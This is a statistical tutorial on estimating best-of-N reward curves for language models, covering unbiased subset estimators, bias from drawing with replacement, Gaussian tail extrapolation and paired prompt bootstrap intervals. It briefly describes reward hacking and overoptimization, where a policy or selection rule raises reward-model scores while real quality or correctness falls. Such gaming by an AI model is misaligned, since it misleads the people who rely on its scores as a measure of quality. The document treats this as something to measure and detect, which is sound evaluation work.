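# Evaluating Reward-Model Training with Best-of-N Reward Curves and Paired Bootstrap Confidence Intervals

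## What is a best-of-N reward curve, and why draw one for a trained model?

A best-of-N reward curve is a graph of how well a language model scores when a system samples N answers to each question and keeps only the best. The horizontal axis gives N, and the vertical axis gives the expected score of the best answer, averaged over a set of test questions. Researchers draw these curves mainly to compare models, often two copies of one model that were trained differently. They want to know whether one copy scores higher when N is 1, when N is a few hundred, or throughout that range.

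### Policies, reward models and training

A language model takes a text input, called a *prompt*, and generates an answer that is partly random, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different answers. The literature therefore treats the model as a *policy*, which is a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. A *reward model* is a separate trained model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a measure of how good the answer is.

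Developers usually fit reward models to human comparisons. A labeler sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one, and the reward model learns to score the chosen answer higher. In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a system that browses the web to answer questions, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that labelers prefer one answer to the other. An answer that scores one point higher is therefore predicted to be preferred about 73% of the time. Scores can be negative, zero often has no special meaning, and a one-point gap under one reward model need not mean the same as a one-point gap under another.

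Training against a reward model means adjusting the policy so that its answers score higher on average. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, write the standard objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,R(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where x is a prompt, y an answer from the policy π, and R the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty for drift. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from a reference policy, normally the model that training started from, and β sets the price of moving. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes the penalty as useful for keeping training stable and for holding down reward hacking, where a policy earns high scores from the reward model and low ones from people.

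A common algorithm for this kind of training is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

### Selecting the best of N answers

The objective above concerns one answer at a time, but a system that uses the trained model can generate several. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines best-of-N selection as drawing N independent answers from the policy, scoring each with the reward model and returning the one with the highest score. This requires no further training, but it takes N generations and N scorings instead of a single generation.

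How much a policy gains from best-of-N selection depends on how much its scores vary, which the mean score doesn't show. Suppose one policy's answers to a prompt always score 5, while another's score 0 half the time and 10 the other half. Both have a mean of 5. If we pick the better of two answers, the first policy still gets 5, but the second averages 7.5, because both of its answers score 0 only a quarter of the time. If we pick the best of four, the second policy averages about 9.4.

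So the quantity of interest for a prompt x is the expected maximum score of N independent answers:

$$V_N(x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le N}R(x,y_i)\Big],\qquad y_1,\dots,y_N\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x).$$

Averaging this over prompts gives the policy's *best-of-N value*, written bo1, bo2, bo128 and so on. The value bo1 is the mean score of a single answer. Plotting the best-of-N value against N gives the best-of-N curve, which some papers call a frontier. These values are expectations, so an evaluator has to estimate them from a finite set of scored answers.

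Best-of-N takes the maximum score within each prompt before averaging over prompts, and this order matters. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the best-of-N value is the chance that at least one of N answers is correct, which, as *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) notes, is pass@k with k in place of N. Consider one policy that solves every prompt half the time and another that always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest. Both have a bo1 of 0.5, and their scores pooled across prompts would have the same histogram. But bo2 is 0.75 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second, which stays at 0.5 for any N because selection helps only when answers to the same prompt vary in score.

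The curve also can never fall, because one more answer either raises the maximum reward or leaves it unchanged. An upward slope alone therefore doesn't show that the policy is good. The curve's height, its steepness and its position relative to another curve are informative.

### The Gaussian case, and two curves that cross

When the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (the spread), the best-of-N value has a simple form. Each score is μ plus σ times a standard normal draw, and the largest draw gives the largest score, so

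$$V_N=\mu+c_N\,\sigma,$$

where $c_N$ is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws. It depends on N and nothing else. After averaging over prompts the formula keeps its shape, with the average mean and the average within-prompt spread in place of μ and σ.

The table gives $c_N$ and the curves of two invented policies. Policy A has a mean of 3 and a spread of 2. Policy B has a lower mean, 1.8, and a wider spread, 3.

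| N | $c_N$ | Policy A | Policy B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.80 | −1.20 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.12 | 3.48 | −0.64 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 5.06 | 4.89 | −0.17 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 5.84 | 6.06 | +0.22 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 6.54 | 7.11 | +0.57 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 7.14 | 8.01 | +0.87 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 7.68 | 8.82 | +1.14 |
| 128 | 2.59 | 8.18 | 9.57 | +1.39 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 8.66 | 10.29 | +1.63 |

Policy B starts 1.2 points behind policy A, but its spread is larger by exactly 1, so B's expected reward minus A's is $c_N-1.2$ at any N. The curves cross when $c_N$ passes 1.2, between five and six answers. In general, they cross where $c_N$ equals the difference in means divided by the difference in spreads. A policy with both the higher mean and the wider spread leads at every N. Here the better policy depends on the budget tested, with A ahead on single answers and B ahead at bo256.

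The N column doubles from row to row, and researchers usually plot N on a logarithmic horizontal axis, which gives every doubling the same width. Returns diminish quickly. Going from one answer to two adds 0.56 spreads to the expected score, while going from 128 to 256 adds 0.24 and requires 128 more answers. On a linear axis, that last doubling would take up half the width of the plot, and the budgets from 1 to 16, where the curves climb fastest and A and B change places, would be squeezed into a narrow strip at the left edge.

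Even on that axis, a Gaussian curve flattens slightly, because the constant $c_N$ grows like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for large N. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use this standard limit in their theory in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. It is a poor substitute for the table at ordinary budgets. At N = 256, it gives 3.33 rather than 2.83.

Reward curves do cross in practice. Li and colleagues tested several methods against GRPO, including "BoN-max second", which gives credit only to the top answer in each training group, in proportion to its lead over the runner-up. GRPO scored higher at bo1 (−1.13 against −1.45) and slightly higher at bo2, but lower from bo4 onward, with 12.15 against 12.51 at bo128. The gaps at bo2 and bo4 are both under a tenth of a point, so the exact crossing point is uncertain.

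In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) trained one copy of the model Gemma 2 9B for success in a single attempt and another for success in at least one of eight. At test time, the single-attempt copy solved more mathematics problems than the other with one attempt per problem (22.2% to 20.7%), but fewer with sixteen (42.6% to 48.4%).

Real scores are not quite Gaussian, as the figures from Li and colleagues show. Their GRPO policy rises from −1.13 at bo1 to 2.23 at bo2, which implies a spread of about 5.9 under the formula. With that spread, the formula gives about 15.7 at bo256, but the measured value is 13.3. The best answers score lower than the bulk of the distribution would suggest.

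A weaker form of the formula still holds, however, because only the top scores matter at large N. Li and colleagues prove that if the upper share 2α of the distribution has a Gaussian shape, then $\mu+c_N\sigma$ is correct to within an error that shrinks like $(1-2\alpha)^N$. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the Gaussian that fits the top scores, and they can differ from those of all the scores.

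The evidence for Gaussian tails is decent but not overwhelming. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, shows histograms of 5,000 scores for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. Both histograms have a lopsided body and a tail close to Gaussian. In the later work, the researchers compared each prompt's scores between the 80th and 99th percentiles with normal quantiles and got a median R² of about 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because sorted scores always rise and a straight line fits most rising sequences fairly well.

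### From a selection method to a training target

Best-of-N curves were first used to test metrics rather than policies. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers took one fixed model that summarized Reddit posts, used each of several metrics to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries, and plotted human preference for the chosen summaries against N. Quality peaked at a smaller N, and at a lower level, with ROUGE, an older measure of word overlap with a reference summary, than with their reward models.

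The same paper uses KL divergence to measure how far best-of-N selection moves the distribution of answers away from the original policy, and gives it as $\ln N-(N-1)/N$. When N is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 to this value, so equal steps on a logarithmic N axis represent roughly equal increases in selection pressure. Aouad and colleagues still use this measure, on curves that run to N = 8,192.

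A year later, *WebGPT* relied on best-of-N for its main results. Labelers preferred the best of 64 answers from its largest model to that model's single answers 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning against the same reward model, the figure was only 58%, and combining the two methods gave little more than best-of-N alone. One of several possible reasons the paper gives is that reinforcement learning lowers the policy's entropy, meaning the variety of its answers. The best argument for drawing a trained model's whole curve is that training can raise the mean reward while narrowing the spread, and a comparison at N = 1 shows only the higher mean.

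*Llama 2* contains plots much closer to the kind discussed here, with reward on the vertical axis and N from 1 to 100 on the horizontal. One shows that the maximum score among N answers rises with N while the median stays flat. Meta's researchers interpret the gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning the model on its own best answers. Another pair of plots shows the maximum for a model before and after reinforcement learning, at several sampling temperatures (the setting that controls how random the answers are). The best temperature changed with training and was between 1.2 and 1.3 for the later model when it sampled 10 to 100 answers. A curve therefore depends on both the policy and its sampling settings, and a comparison that changes both at once is hard to interpret.

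*WebGPT* had suggested training for best-of-N itself as a direction for future research, and by 2025 and 2026 this was an active area. Walder and Karkhanis derived a training signal for the expected maximum of k answers, for any k up to the number sampled in training. Li and colleagues addressed the case where the system will sample far more answers per prompt in use than is practical during training. Their method, tail-extrapolated advantage (TEA), samples 64 answers, measures the mean and spread of the top quarter of scores, and uses the Gaussian formula to extrapolate to a target such as N = 128. By November 2026, *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* was treating best-of-k as one instance of a broader aim, training for the usefulness of a whole set of answers. Developers who train a policy in these ways are no longer aiming to improve the mean score of one answer.

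### Two doubts about a gap between curves

In Li and colleagues' main experiment, on 250 held-out prompts, the TEA curve lies above the GRPO curve at every N from 1 to 256. TEA's reward is 0.58 against GRPO's −1.13 at bo1, and 13.72 against 12.15 at bo128. A skeptical reader could question this result on two different grounds.

One doubt is whether the gap in score is real. A different set of 250 prompts, or fresh answers to the same ones, would give different curves, and the lead might shrink or vanish. More data can settle this statistical question.

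The other is to accept the gap and doubt that the score measures quality. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model to pick the best of up to 512 answers to grade-school mathematics problems, then checked whether the chosen answers were correct. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by N = 512, even though the expected reward score of the chosen answers cannot fall as N grows. They needed a measure of correctness from outside the reward model to detect this decline, because more prompts and samples would only have measured it more precisely.

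## How is each point on the curve estimated from a fixed set of samples?

The best-of-N value is an expectation. To estimate it, evaluators sample M answers to each prompt once, score them all, and use the same M scores for every N up to M. A pool of 256 answers contains 128 separate pairs, 64 separate sets of four, and so on. Evaluators could instead run best-of-N selection many times on each prompt and average the winning scores, but this would waste answers. A single run at each of the budgets 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 takes 511 answers per prompt and gives only one noisy winner per budget.

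The saving matters because generating and scoring answers takes far more compute than any arithmetic on the scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) estimate that producing 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scoring them with two reward models takes about 700 GPU-hours, so repeating that for every point on a curve would be impractical.

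Sharing a pool also makes errors at different N move together, since one freakishly good answer raises the estimate at every budget.

### The grouped estimator

Li and colleagues sample M = 256 answers to each held-out prompt and score them. For a budget N that divides 256, they cut the list of scores into 256/N consecutive groups of N, take the highest score in each group, and average those maxima. This gives one number per prompt, and the average over prompts is the point on the curve. In symbols, the estimate for one prompt is

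$$\hat V_N^{\,\mathrm{group}}=\frac{N}{M}\sum_{g=1}^{M/N}\ \max_{i\in\text{group }g} r_i .$$

If a prompt has four answers that score 3, 1, 4 and 2, in that order, and N = 2, the groups are (3, 1) and (4, 2). Their maxima are 3 and 4, so the estimate is the mean, 3.5.

The method is easy to check by eye, but it leaves few groups at large N, where best-of-N is most interesting. With M = 256, there are 128 groups at bo2, two at bo128 and one at bo256, where the estimate for a prompt is the highest score in its pool. The method also leaves some answers unused unless N divides M. At N = 100, two groups would use 200 answers and leave out 56.

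The estimate also depends on the order of the list. If the same four scores had come out as 1, 2, 3, 4, the groups would have been (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the estimate would have been 3. A random order doesn't bias the estimate, but an order related to the scores can. For example, an inference server might store short answers first because they finish first, while the reward model scores long answers higher. Each group would then contain answers with similar scores, and the maxima would be too low on average. Shuffling the list before grouping prevents this.

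### Averaging over every subset

The estimate can use all six pairs of the four answers, not just neighboring pairs. The higher score is 2 in one pair, 3 in two and 4 in three, so the average maximum is 20/6, or about 3.33.

Nobody has to list the subsets to compute this. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and write $r_{(i)}$ for the i-th smallest. That score is the maximum of a subset when the subset contains it and draws its other N − 1 members from the i − 1 scores below it, which can happen in $\binom{i-1}{N-1}$ ways. The all-subsets estimator is therefore a weighted average of the sorted scores:

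$$\hat V_N^{\,\mathrm{all}}=\sum_{i=N}^{M} w_i\, r_{(i)},\qquad w_i=\frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}} .$$

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that their average over many hypothetical pools equals the true best-of-N value. Any N answers chosen from the pool without looking at their scores are independent draws from the policy, so the expected value of their maximum is the true best-of-N value. Each estimator averages such maxima. Overlap between subsets makes the maxima correlated, but correlation doesn't change the expected value of their average.

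Averaging the grouped estimate over every possible ordering of the list gives the all-subsets estimate, because each subset of N appears as a group equally often. The 24 orderings of the four scores produce only three distinct pairings, with grouped estimates of 3, 3.5 and 3.5, which average 3.33. The variance of the grouped estimator is therefore the variance of the all-subsets estimator plus any variance the ordering adds, so it can never be lower. The two estimates are equal at N = M, where there is only one subset, and at N = 1, where both are the mean of all the scores.

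Averaging over all subsets of size N is only slightly more precise than splitting the samples into separate groups of N, because the subsets overlap so heavily that they add little information. At M = 256 and N = 128, there are about 6 × 10⁷⁵ subsets and only two groups. For normally distributed scores, using all subsets lowers the variance by about 15% when N = 2 and the pool is large, and by closer to 10% when N = M/2. Li and colleagues therefore lost little precision by grouping. The all-subsets estimator is still the better default because it works for any N, doesn't depend on the order of the list, and requires no further answers.

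A true best-of-N curve cannot fall as N grows, but an estimated curve can fall by chance if each point uses fresh answers. All-subsets estimates from one pool never fall, and grouped estimates never fall if N doubles at each step, because the maximum of two merged groups is at least the average of their separate maxima.

### Computing the weights, and ties

Coding the formula directly invites overflow. The number of subsets at M = 256 and N = 128 is already too large for single-precision arithmetic, and for pools a little over 1,000 the largest counts exceed double precision as well. The weights themselves are harmless numbers between 0 and 1, so it is better to compute each from its neighbor, starting at the top score:

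$$w_M=\frac{N}{M},\qquad w_{i-1}=w_i\,\frac{i-N}{i-1}.$$

For the four scores and N = 2, this gives a weight of 1/2 to the score of 4, 1/3 to the 3, 1/6 to the 2, and 0 to the 1. Working with logarithms of factorials and exponentiating at the end is equally safe.

The recurrence also shows how few answers matter. The top answer always has weight N/M, and at N = M/2 the weights roughly halve with each step down the ranking. With M = 256, the ten best answers therefore carry about 99.9% of the weight at bo128.

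Ties need no special treatment here. If two answers have the same score, either can come first in the sorted list, since the maximum is the same number. In the extreme case all scores are 0 or 1. With c ones among the M scores, the weighted sum collapses to

$$1-\binom{M-c}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N},$$

the share of subsets that contain at least one correct answer. This is the usual unbiased estimator of pass@k, with N in place of k.

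### Why drawing with replacement gives low values

One shortcut is to draw N scores at random from the pool, record the highest, repeat this many thousands of times and average the recorded scores. Whether this works depends on whether each score goes back into the pool before the next draw, which is easy to overlook in code.

If the same answer can be drawn twice, the four scores give 16 equally likely ordered pairs. The maximum is 1 in one pair, 2 in three, 3 in five and 4 in seven, so it averages 3.125 rather than 3.33. The average is lower because four of the pairs contain the same answer twice. Those four are best-of-1 draws and average 2.5, while the other twelve average 3.33, so the procedure mixes bo2 and bo1 in a ratio of three to one.

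The same thing happens at any resample size. A resample of N scores that contains only D different answers is a best-of-D draw, and since the curve rises with N, the average is too low. At N = 2 the expected shortfall is exactly (bo2 − bo1)/M. For the GRPO policy in Li and colleagues' main experiment, this is a negligible 0.01 points or so.

The problem is serious at N = M. Each draw misses the top answer with probability 1 − 1/M, so all M draws miss it with probability $(1-1/M)^M$, which is about 0.37 for any sizable pool. A resample of 256 from 256 contains about 162 different answers on average. GRPO's measured curve rises by 1.12 points between bo128 and bo256, so drawing with replacement would make its bo256 value about 0.7 points too low. The TEA policy's value would be too low by nearly as much, so the gap between the two would barely change. However, the errors cancel only when the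 curves have similar slopes, which an evaluator cannot assume.

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Majority of the Bests*, where they estimate which final answer best-of-N selects most often. When resamples are as large as the pool, the top-scoring answer receives a probability of at least 0.632, even if its lead is small. They therefore use much smaller resamples, and prove that the estimated distribution converges to the true one if the resample size grows without limit while shrinking as a share of the pool. With resamples of 8, drawing from the whole pool estimated the distribution of selected answers more accurately than splitting the pool into separate groups of 8, at every pool size they plotted. This suggests that reusing answers is worthwhile as long as N is well below M.

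For the best-of-N value itself, a simpler way to avoid bias is to draw random subsets of the scores without replacement. This gives an unbiased estimate at any N up to M, with a little simulation noise that the exact weights avoid. The method suits rules that have no simple formula. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* uses it to simulate a system that decides, after one batch of answers, whether to request another. It stores 960 scores for each prompt, draws a batch of up to 320 without replacement, and takes any second batch from the remaining scores.

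### An earlier dispute, over hyperparameter search

Researchers had already debated this statistic for hyperparameter search. Hyperparameters are choices, such as the learning rate, that a developer fixes before training, and a common way to set them is to try random combinations and keep the best. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting the expected validation score of the best of n trials as a curve over n, because which model scores higher can depend on n. On a sentiment classification task, logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and a neural network did for larger ones.

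Dodge and colleagues estimated the whole curve from the trials that a developer had already run, 50 per model in this example. Their formula treats the observed scores as though they were the full distribution. With B trials and no ties, the j-th smallest score gets weight $(j^n-(j-1)^n)/B^n$. Simulating the curve by drawing with replacement approaches the same estimate as the number of draws goes to infinity. They correctly presented the formula as an improvement on the simulation because it removes the noise of a finite number of draws, but it leaves the bias unchanged.

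Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimator is too low on average for every n above 1 unless all the scores are identical, and proposed the all-subsets estimator as an unbiased replacement. To see whether the bias mattered, they smoothed the tuning results of four real networks into distributions, treated those as the truth, and simulated tuning runs. In one case with 25 trials, the average estimate ranked the weaker of two networks higher for budgets from 20 to 25. The bias grew as n approached the number of trials, just as it does when N approaches M.

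They also counted how often the estimate fell below the true value, and found that this happened more often as n increased. This evidence is a bit weaker than it looks because they use 50% as the benchmark for an unbiased estimator. Maxima have a long upper tail, so even an unbiased estimate of one can fall below its mean more than half the time. For the Gumbel distribution, the standard limiting distribution of a maximum, the figure is 57%. The proof of bias doesn't depend on this count.

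More worryingly, their nominal 95% confidence intervals, built by resampling 50 trials with replacement, contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20. The trials correspond to answers here, so this is a reason to avoid building intervals by resampling the answers to a prompt. Li and colleagues resample prompts instead.

A follow-up, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), compared the bias, variance and mean squared error of three estimators. Mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so a slightly biased estimator can have a lower error than an unbiased one with higher variance. The unbiased estimator had the highest variance, and the 2019 estimator, which is biased, had the lowest mean squared error. The two biased estimators also led to fewer wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. The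 comparison didn't include the grouped estimator. That estimator is also unbiased, and its variance is at least as high as that of the all-subsets version, so its mean squared error can't be lower than that version's.

The unbiased estimator is still the better choice for reward curves, because a reward curve averages over hundreds of pools, while a tuning curve comes from just one. Suppose that scores are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ on every prompt, and that N = M = 256. The highest score in one pool then has a standard deviation of about 0.4σ, while drawing with replacement introduces a bias of about 0.15σ. On one prompt, the biased estimator is more accurate. Averaging over 250 prompts reduces the noise to about 0.025σ but leaves the bias at 0.15σ. The unbiased estimator becomes more accurate after only a handful of prompts.

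### Selecting by one score and averaging another

Everything so far has used the same score to choose the winner and to report its value. An evaluator may instead want to let the reward model choose and then report something else about the chosen answer, such as whether it is correct. The weights carry over unchanged. Coste and colleagues sort the answers by the score that does the selecting, and average the other score with the all-subsets weights:

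$$\hat Q_N=\sum_{i=N}^{M}\frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\;q_{(i)},$$

where $q_{(i)}$ is the second score of the answer that ranks i-th from the bottom on the first. They credit the estimator to *WebGPT*. In their experiments a small "proxy" reward model selects and a much larger "gold" model, which stands in for human judgment, supplies the second score.

Suppose that in the worked prompt the answers with rewards 2 and 3 are correct and the other two are wrong. The table shows each answer's weight at every N and the two resulting averages.

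| | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1, wrong | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward 2, correct | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward 3, correct | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Reward 4, wrong | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Expected reward** | 2.50 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| **Expected share correct** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Reward rises at every step while correctness falls to zero. The estimate for the second score is still unbiased, but it no longer has to rise with N. This makes it useful for detecting overoptimization, where a policy or selection rule pushes the reward score so high that quality stalls or falls.

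Ties matter in this version because if two answers have equal rewards but only one is correct, their order in the sorted list changes the result. Giving each answer the average of their two weights is equivalent to breaking the tie at random.

At large N, most of the weight falls on a few answers, so an evaluator who pays for each quality judgment can leave the rest unjudged. At bo128 from a pool of 256, judging the top ten answers per prompt is enough for almost any purpose. But the estimate then depends on few judgments per prompt, so a noisy judge adds more error than at small N.

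### Budgets larger than the pool

None of these methods goes past N = M, and no other formula can remove this limit. Suppose each answer scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best-of-N value is then $1-(1-p)^N$, a polynomial of degree N in p. For any rule that turns M scores into an estimate, the expected output is a weighted sum of terms $p^c(1-p)^{M-c}$, one for each possible pool, where c is the number of answers in the pool that score 1. This sum is a polynomial of degree at most M. Two polynomials of different degree cannot agree for every p, so when N exceeds M, no rule is right on average for all policies.

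If a policy gives a brilliant answer once in 1,000 attempts, about 77% of pools of 256 will contain no such answer, and the scores in those pools will provide no evidence that the policy can produce one. Yet a set of 1,000 answers would include at least one 63% of the time. For this reason, Dodge and colleagues made no claims about budgets beyond the trials they ran.

Estimating best-of-N for N larger than the pool requires an assumption about the scores that the pool is too small to contain. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (February 2026) assumes a Gaussian upper tail and predicts the best-of-N value from far fewer than N answers. In Li and colleagues' version, the top 2α share of each prompt's scores must follow a normal tail. The rest can have almost any shape, as long as the fourth moment is bounded, which rules out wildly extreme scores.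 The tail must be smooth, so the assumption doesn't cover scores that are only 0 or 1.

With α = 0.25, the setting they use for training, the calculation begins with the mean m and standard deviation s of the top quarter of the scores. The top quarter of any normal distribution has a mean 1.27 standard deviations above the overall mean, and a standard deviation 0.49 times the overall one. Undoing this truncation and applying the Gaussian formula gives

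$$V_N\approx m+\frac{c_N-1.27}{0.49}\,s ,$$

where $c_N$ is again the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The factor in front of s is about 2.7 at N = 128 and 3.6 at N = 512, so an error in s grows as the target moves away from the data. With 64 answers, s comes from only 16 scores and could easily be off by a fifth.

The larger worry is the shape of the tail. Li and colleagues checked the Gaussian fit only up to the 99th percentile, but the extrapolation depends on scores above that range. The best of 128 answers is on average at the 99.2nd percentile, and the best of 512 is at the 99.8th.

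The published curves allow a rough test of extrapolation to larger N. Between bo32 and bo64, GRPO's value rises by 1.23 points while $c_N$ rises by 0.27, which implies a tail spread of about 4.5. Extrapolating from bo64 with that spread predicts 14.2 at bo512, which matches the value measured from pools of 512 answers. For TEA, the prediction is 15.8 and the measured value is 15.7. Both predictions are very close for an eightfold extrapolation. The method is less accurate for the TEA version of another model, Qwen3-4B, where it predicts about 26.45 at bo256 and the measured value is 26.18. That error of about 0.27 points is trivial compared with TEA's 3.5-point lead over GRPO on that model. In the main experiment, however, the best competing method trained for best-of-N beat GRPO by only 0.26 points at bo256, and extrapolation error could account for all of a lead that small.

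Instead of fitting a Gaussian, *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* takes the exponential of each reward and fits an exponential distribution to the upper half of the results. Under that model, the best-of-N value eventually grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of N, more slowly than with a Gaussian tail, so two evaluators could forecast different curves from the same pool. The fit also placed the best score of a first batch too high in the distribution, which made further sampling look less worthwhile than it was. The researchers corrected for this with a regression trained on other prompts that each had many scored answers. An evaluator without such prompts has little protection against a wrong tail, so for a budget like 512 it is safer to sample 512 answers, as Li and colleagues did for their longest curves.

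## Why resample prompts, and why in pairs?

Li and colleagues measured TEA's 1.57-point lead over GRPO at bo128 on 250 prompts. A 95% confidence interval indicates how much that lead might change with a different set of 250. If many evaluators each drew their own prompts and answers and computed an interval the same way, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true lead, which is the average lead over all the prompts the test set represents.

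Li and colleagues compute their intervals with a paired prompt bootstrap. For two policies A and B, n test prompts and one budget N, it works like this:

1. For each prompt, estimate A's best-of-N value and B's best-of-N value from their scored answers.
2. Subtract A's value from B's, which gives one gap per prompt.
3. Draw n prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
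4. Average the gaps of the drawn prompts.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. Li and colleagues use 1,000 repetitions.
6. Sort the resampled averages and report their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

The reported gap is still the average over the original prompts. The resampled averages scatter around that number rather than around the true gap, so only their spread is informative. Resampling needs no new answers, and 10,000 resamples of 250 numbers take about a second on a laptop.

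A resample of 250 prompts contains about 158 different ones. Repeated answers bias a best-of-N estimate when an evaluator resamples answers, but repeated prompts don't cause this problem here because the quantity in step 4 is an average, not a maximum.

Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979. Philipp Koehn brought the paired version to machine translation in 2004, resampling test sentences and counting how often one system outscored the other. Resampling made sense there because BLEU, the standard translation score, is computed over the whole test set rather than averaged over sentences, so it has no simple error formula. The best-of-N gap is an average, so it does have a simple error formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary in such cases, and he is right for a single point on the curve. Resampling becomes useful when an evaluator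 also wants an interval for a quantity that is harder to handle with a formula, such as the budget at which two curves cross. These methods are not new, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, describes all of its routines as decades old.

### Why the prompt is the unit

Sampling 256 answers to each of 250 prompts gives an evaluator 64,000 scores per policy, but the 256 answers to one prompt are evidence about that prompt only, so the scores are not 64,000 independent data points. If the test set happens to include an unusually easy prompt, all 256 of its answers tend to score higher, and sampling another thousand wouldn't reveal that the prompt was unusual.

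Suppose a policy's mean score has a standard deviation of 6 across prompts, and the scores of answers to the same prompt also have a standard deviation of 6. Treating all 64,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.03 for bo1. The correct figure is 0.38, more than ten times larger, because there are only 250 independent prompts.

Miller reports a real case of the same mistake. In DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, many questions share a passage, just as many answers here share a prompt. Standard errors that accounted for this grouping were 3.05 times as large as those that ignored it.

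Resampling whole prompts avoids the problem because each prompt keeps all of its measurements when it is drawn. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, resample 965 forecasting questions and keep all five sampled forecasts with each question they draw. Sometimes the right unit is larger than a prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests several paraphrases of each question and resamples questions rather than individual paraphrases, because the paraphrases are not independent. Each group of near-duplicate prompts in a reward-curve test set likewise needs to be resampled as a unit.

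### What more answers can shrink

Write $\delta_i$ for the true gap on prompt i and $e_i$ for the error that comes from sampling a finite number of answers. The evaluator observes $d_i=\delta_i+e_i$. For n independently drawn prompts, the variance of the average gap is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\delta)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_e^2]}{n},$$

where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the sampling error on a prompt. The first term exists because one policy really does lead by more on some prompts than on others. More answers per prompt shrink only the second term. More prompts shrink both.

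Miller gives an example for a single model's accuracy, where scores are 0 or 1 and question difficulty is spread evenly. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third compared with one answer, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Estimating best-of-N values takes more answers than estimating plain averages. At bo1, the sampling variance is inversely proportional to M, the number of answers per prompt. At larger N, the grouped estimator's variance is inversely proportional to the number of groups, which may be only one or two. Li and colleagues' intervals for runs with 512 answers per prompt give a way to estimate how much this matters. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so dividing its width by 3.92 and multiplying by √250 gives the standard deviation of the per-prompt gaps.

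| N | Groups per prompt | 95% interval for TEA minus GRPO | Implied spread of gaps | Implied variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4 | 1.307 to 1.828 | 2.10 | 4.4 |
| 256 | 2 | 1.177 to 1.768 | 2.38 | 5.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 1.149 to 1.865 | 2.89 | 8.3 |

Going from four groups to two adds about 1.3 to the variance, and going from two to one adds about 2.7. We would expect this if the sampling noise doubles whenever the number of groups halves, while the variance of the true gaps stays the same. Solving for the two parts gives a true-gap variance of about 3, plus sampling noise of about 1.3 at bo128 and 5.3 at bo512. The noise would then be roughly 30% of the variance at bo128 and nearly two-thirds at bo512. These figures are rough because they rest on three intervals that each have some simulation error, and the variance of the true gaps could change with N. If they are about right, even unlimited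 answers would narrow the bo128 interval by only a sixth.

### Why resampling the answers too counts noise twice

Resampling prompts and then resampling the answers within each drawn prompt makes the interval too wide, even though the answers are random.

The observed gaps already contain the sampling error. When the bootstrap draws prompts, it draws noisy gaps, and their spread reflects both terms of the variance formula. Redrawing the answers adds a second helping of noise to each gap, so the resampled averages have a variance of about

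$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\delta)+2\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma_e^2]}{n}.$$

With the rough figures above, the interval would be about 14% too wide at bo128 and 28% too wide at bo512. In the worst case, the two policies are equally good on every prompt, so all the variance is noise and the interval is 41% too wide. Redrawing answers with replacement also lowers the best-of-N values, so the interval would be off-center.

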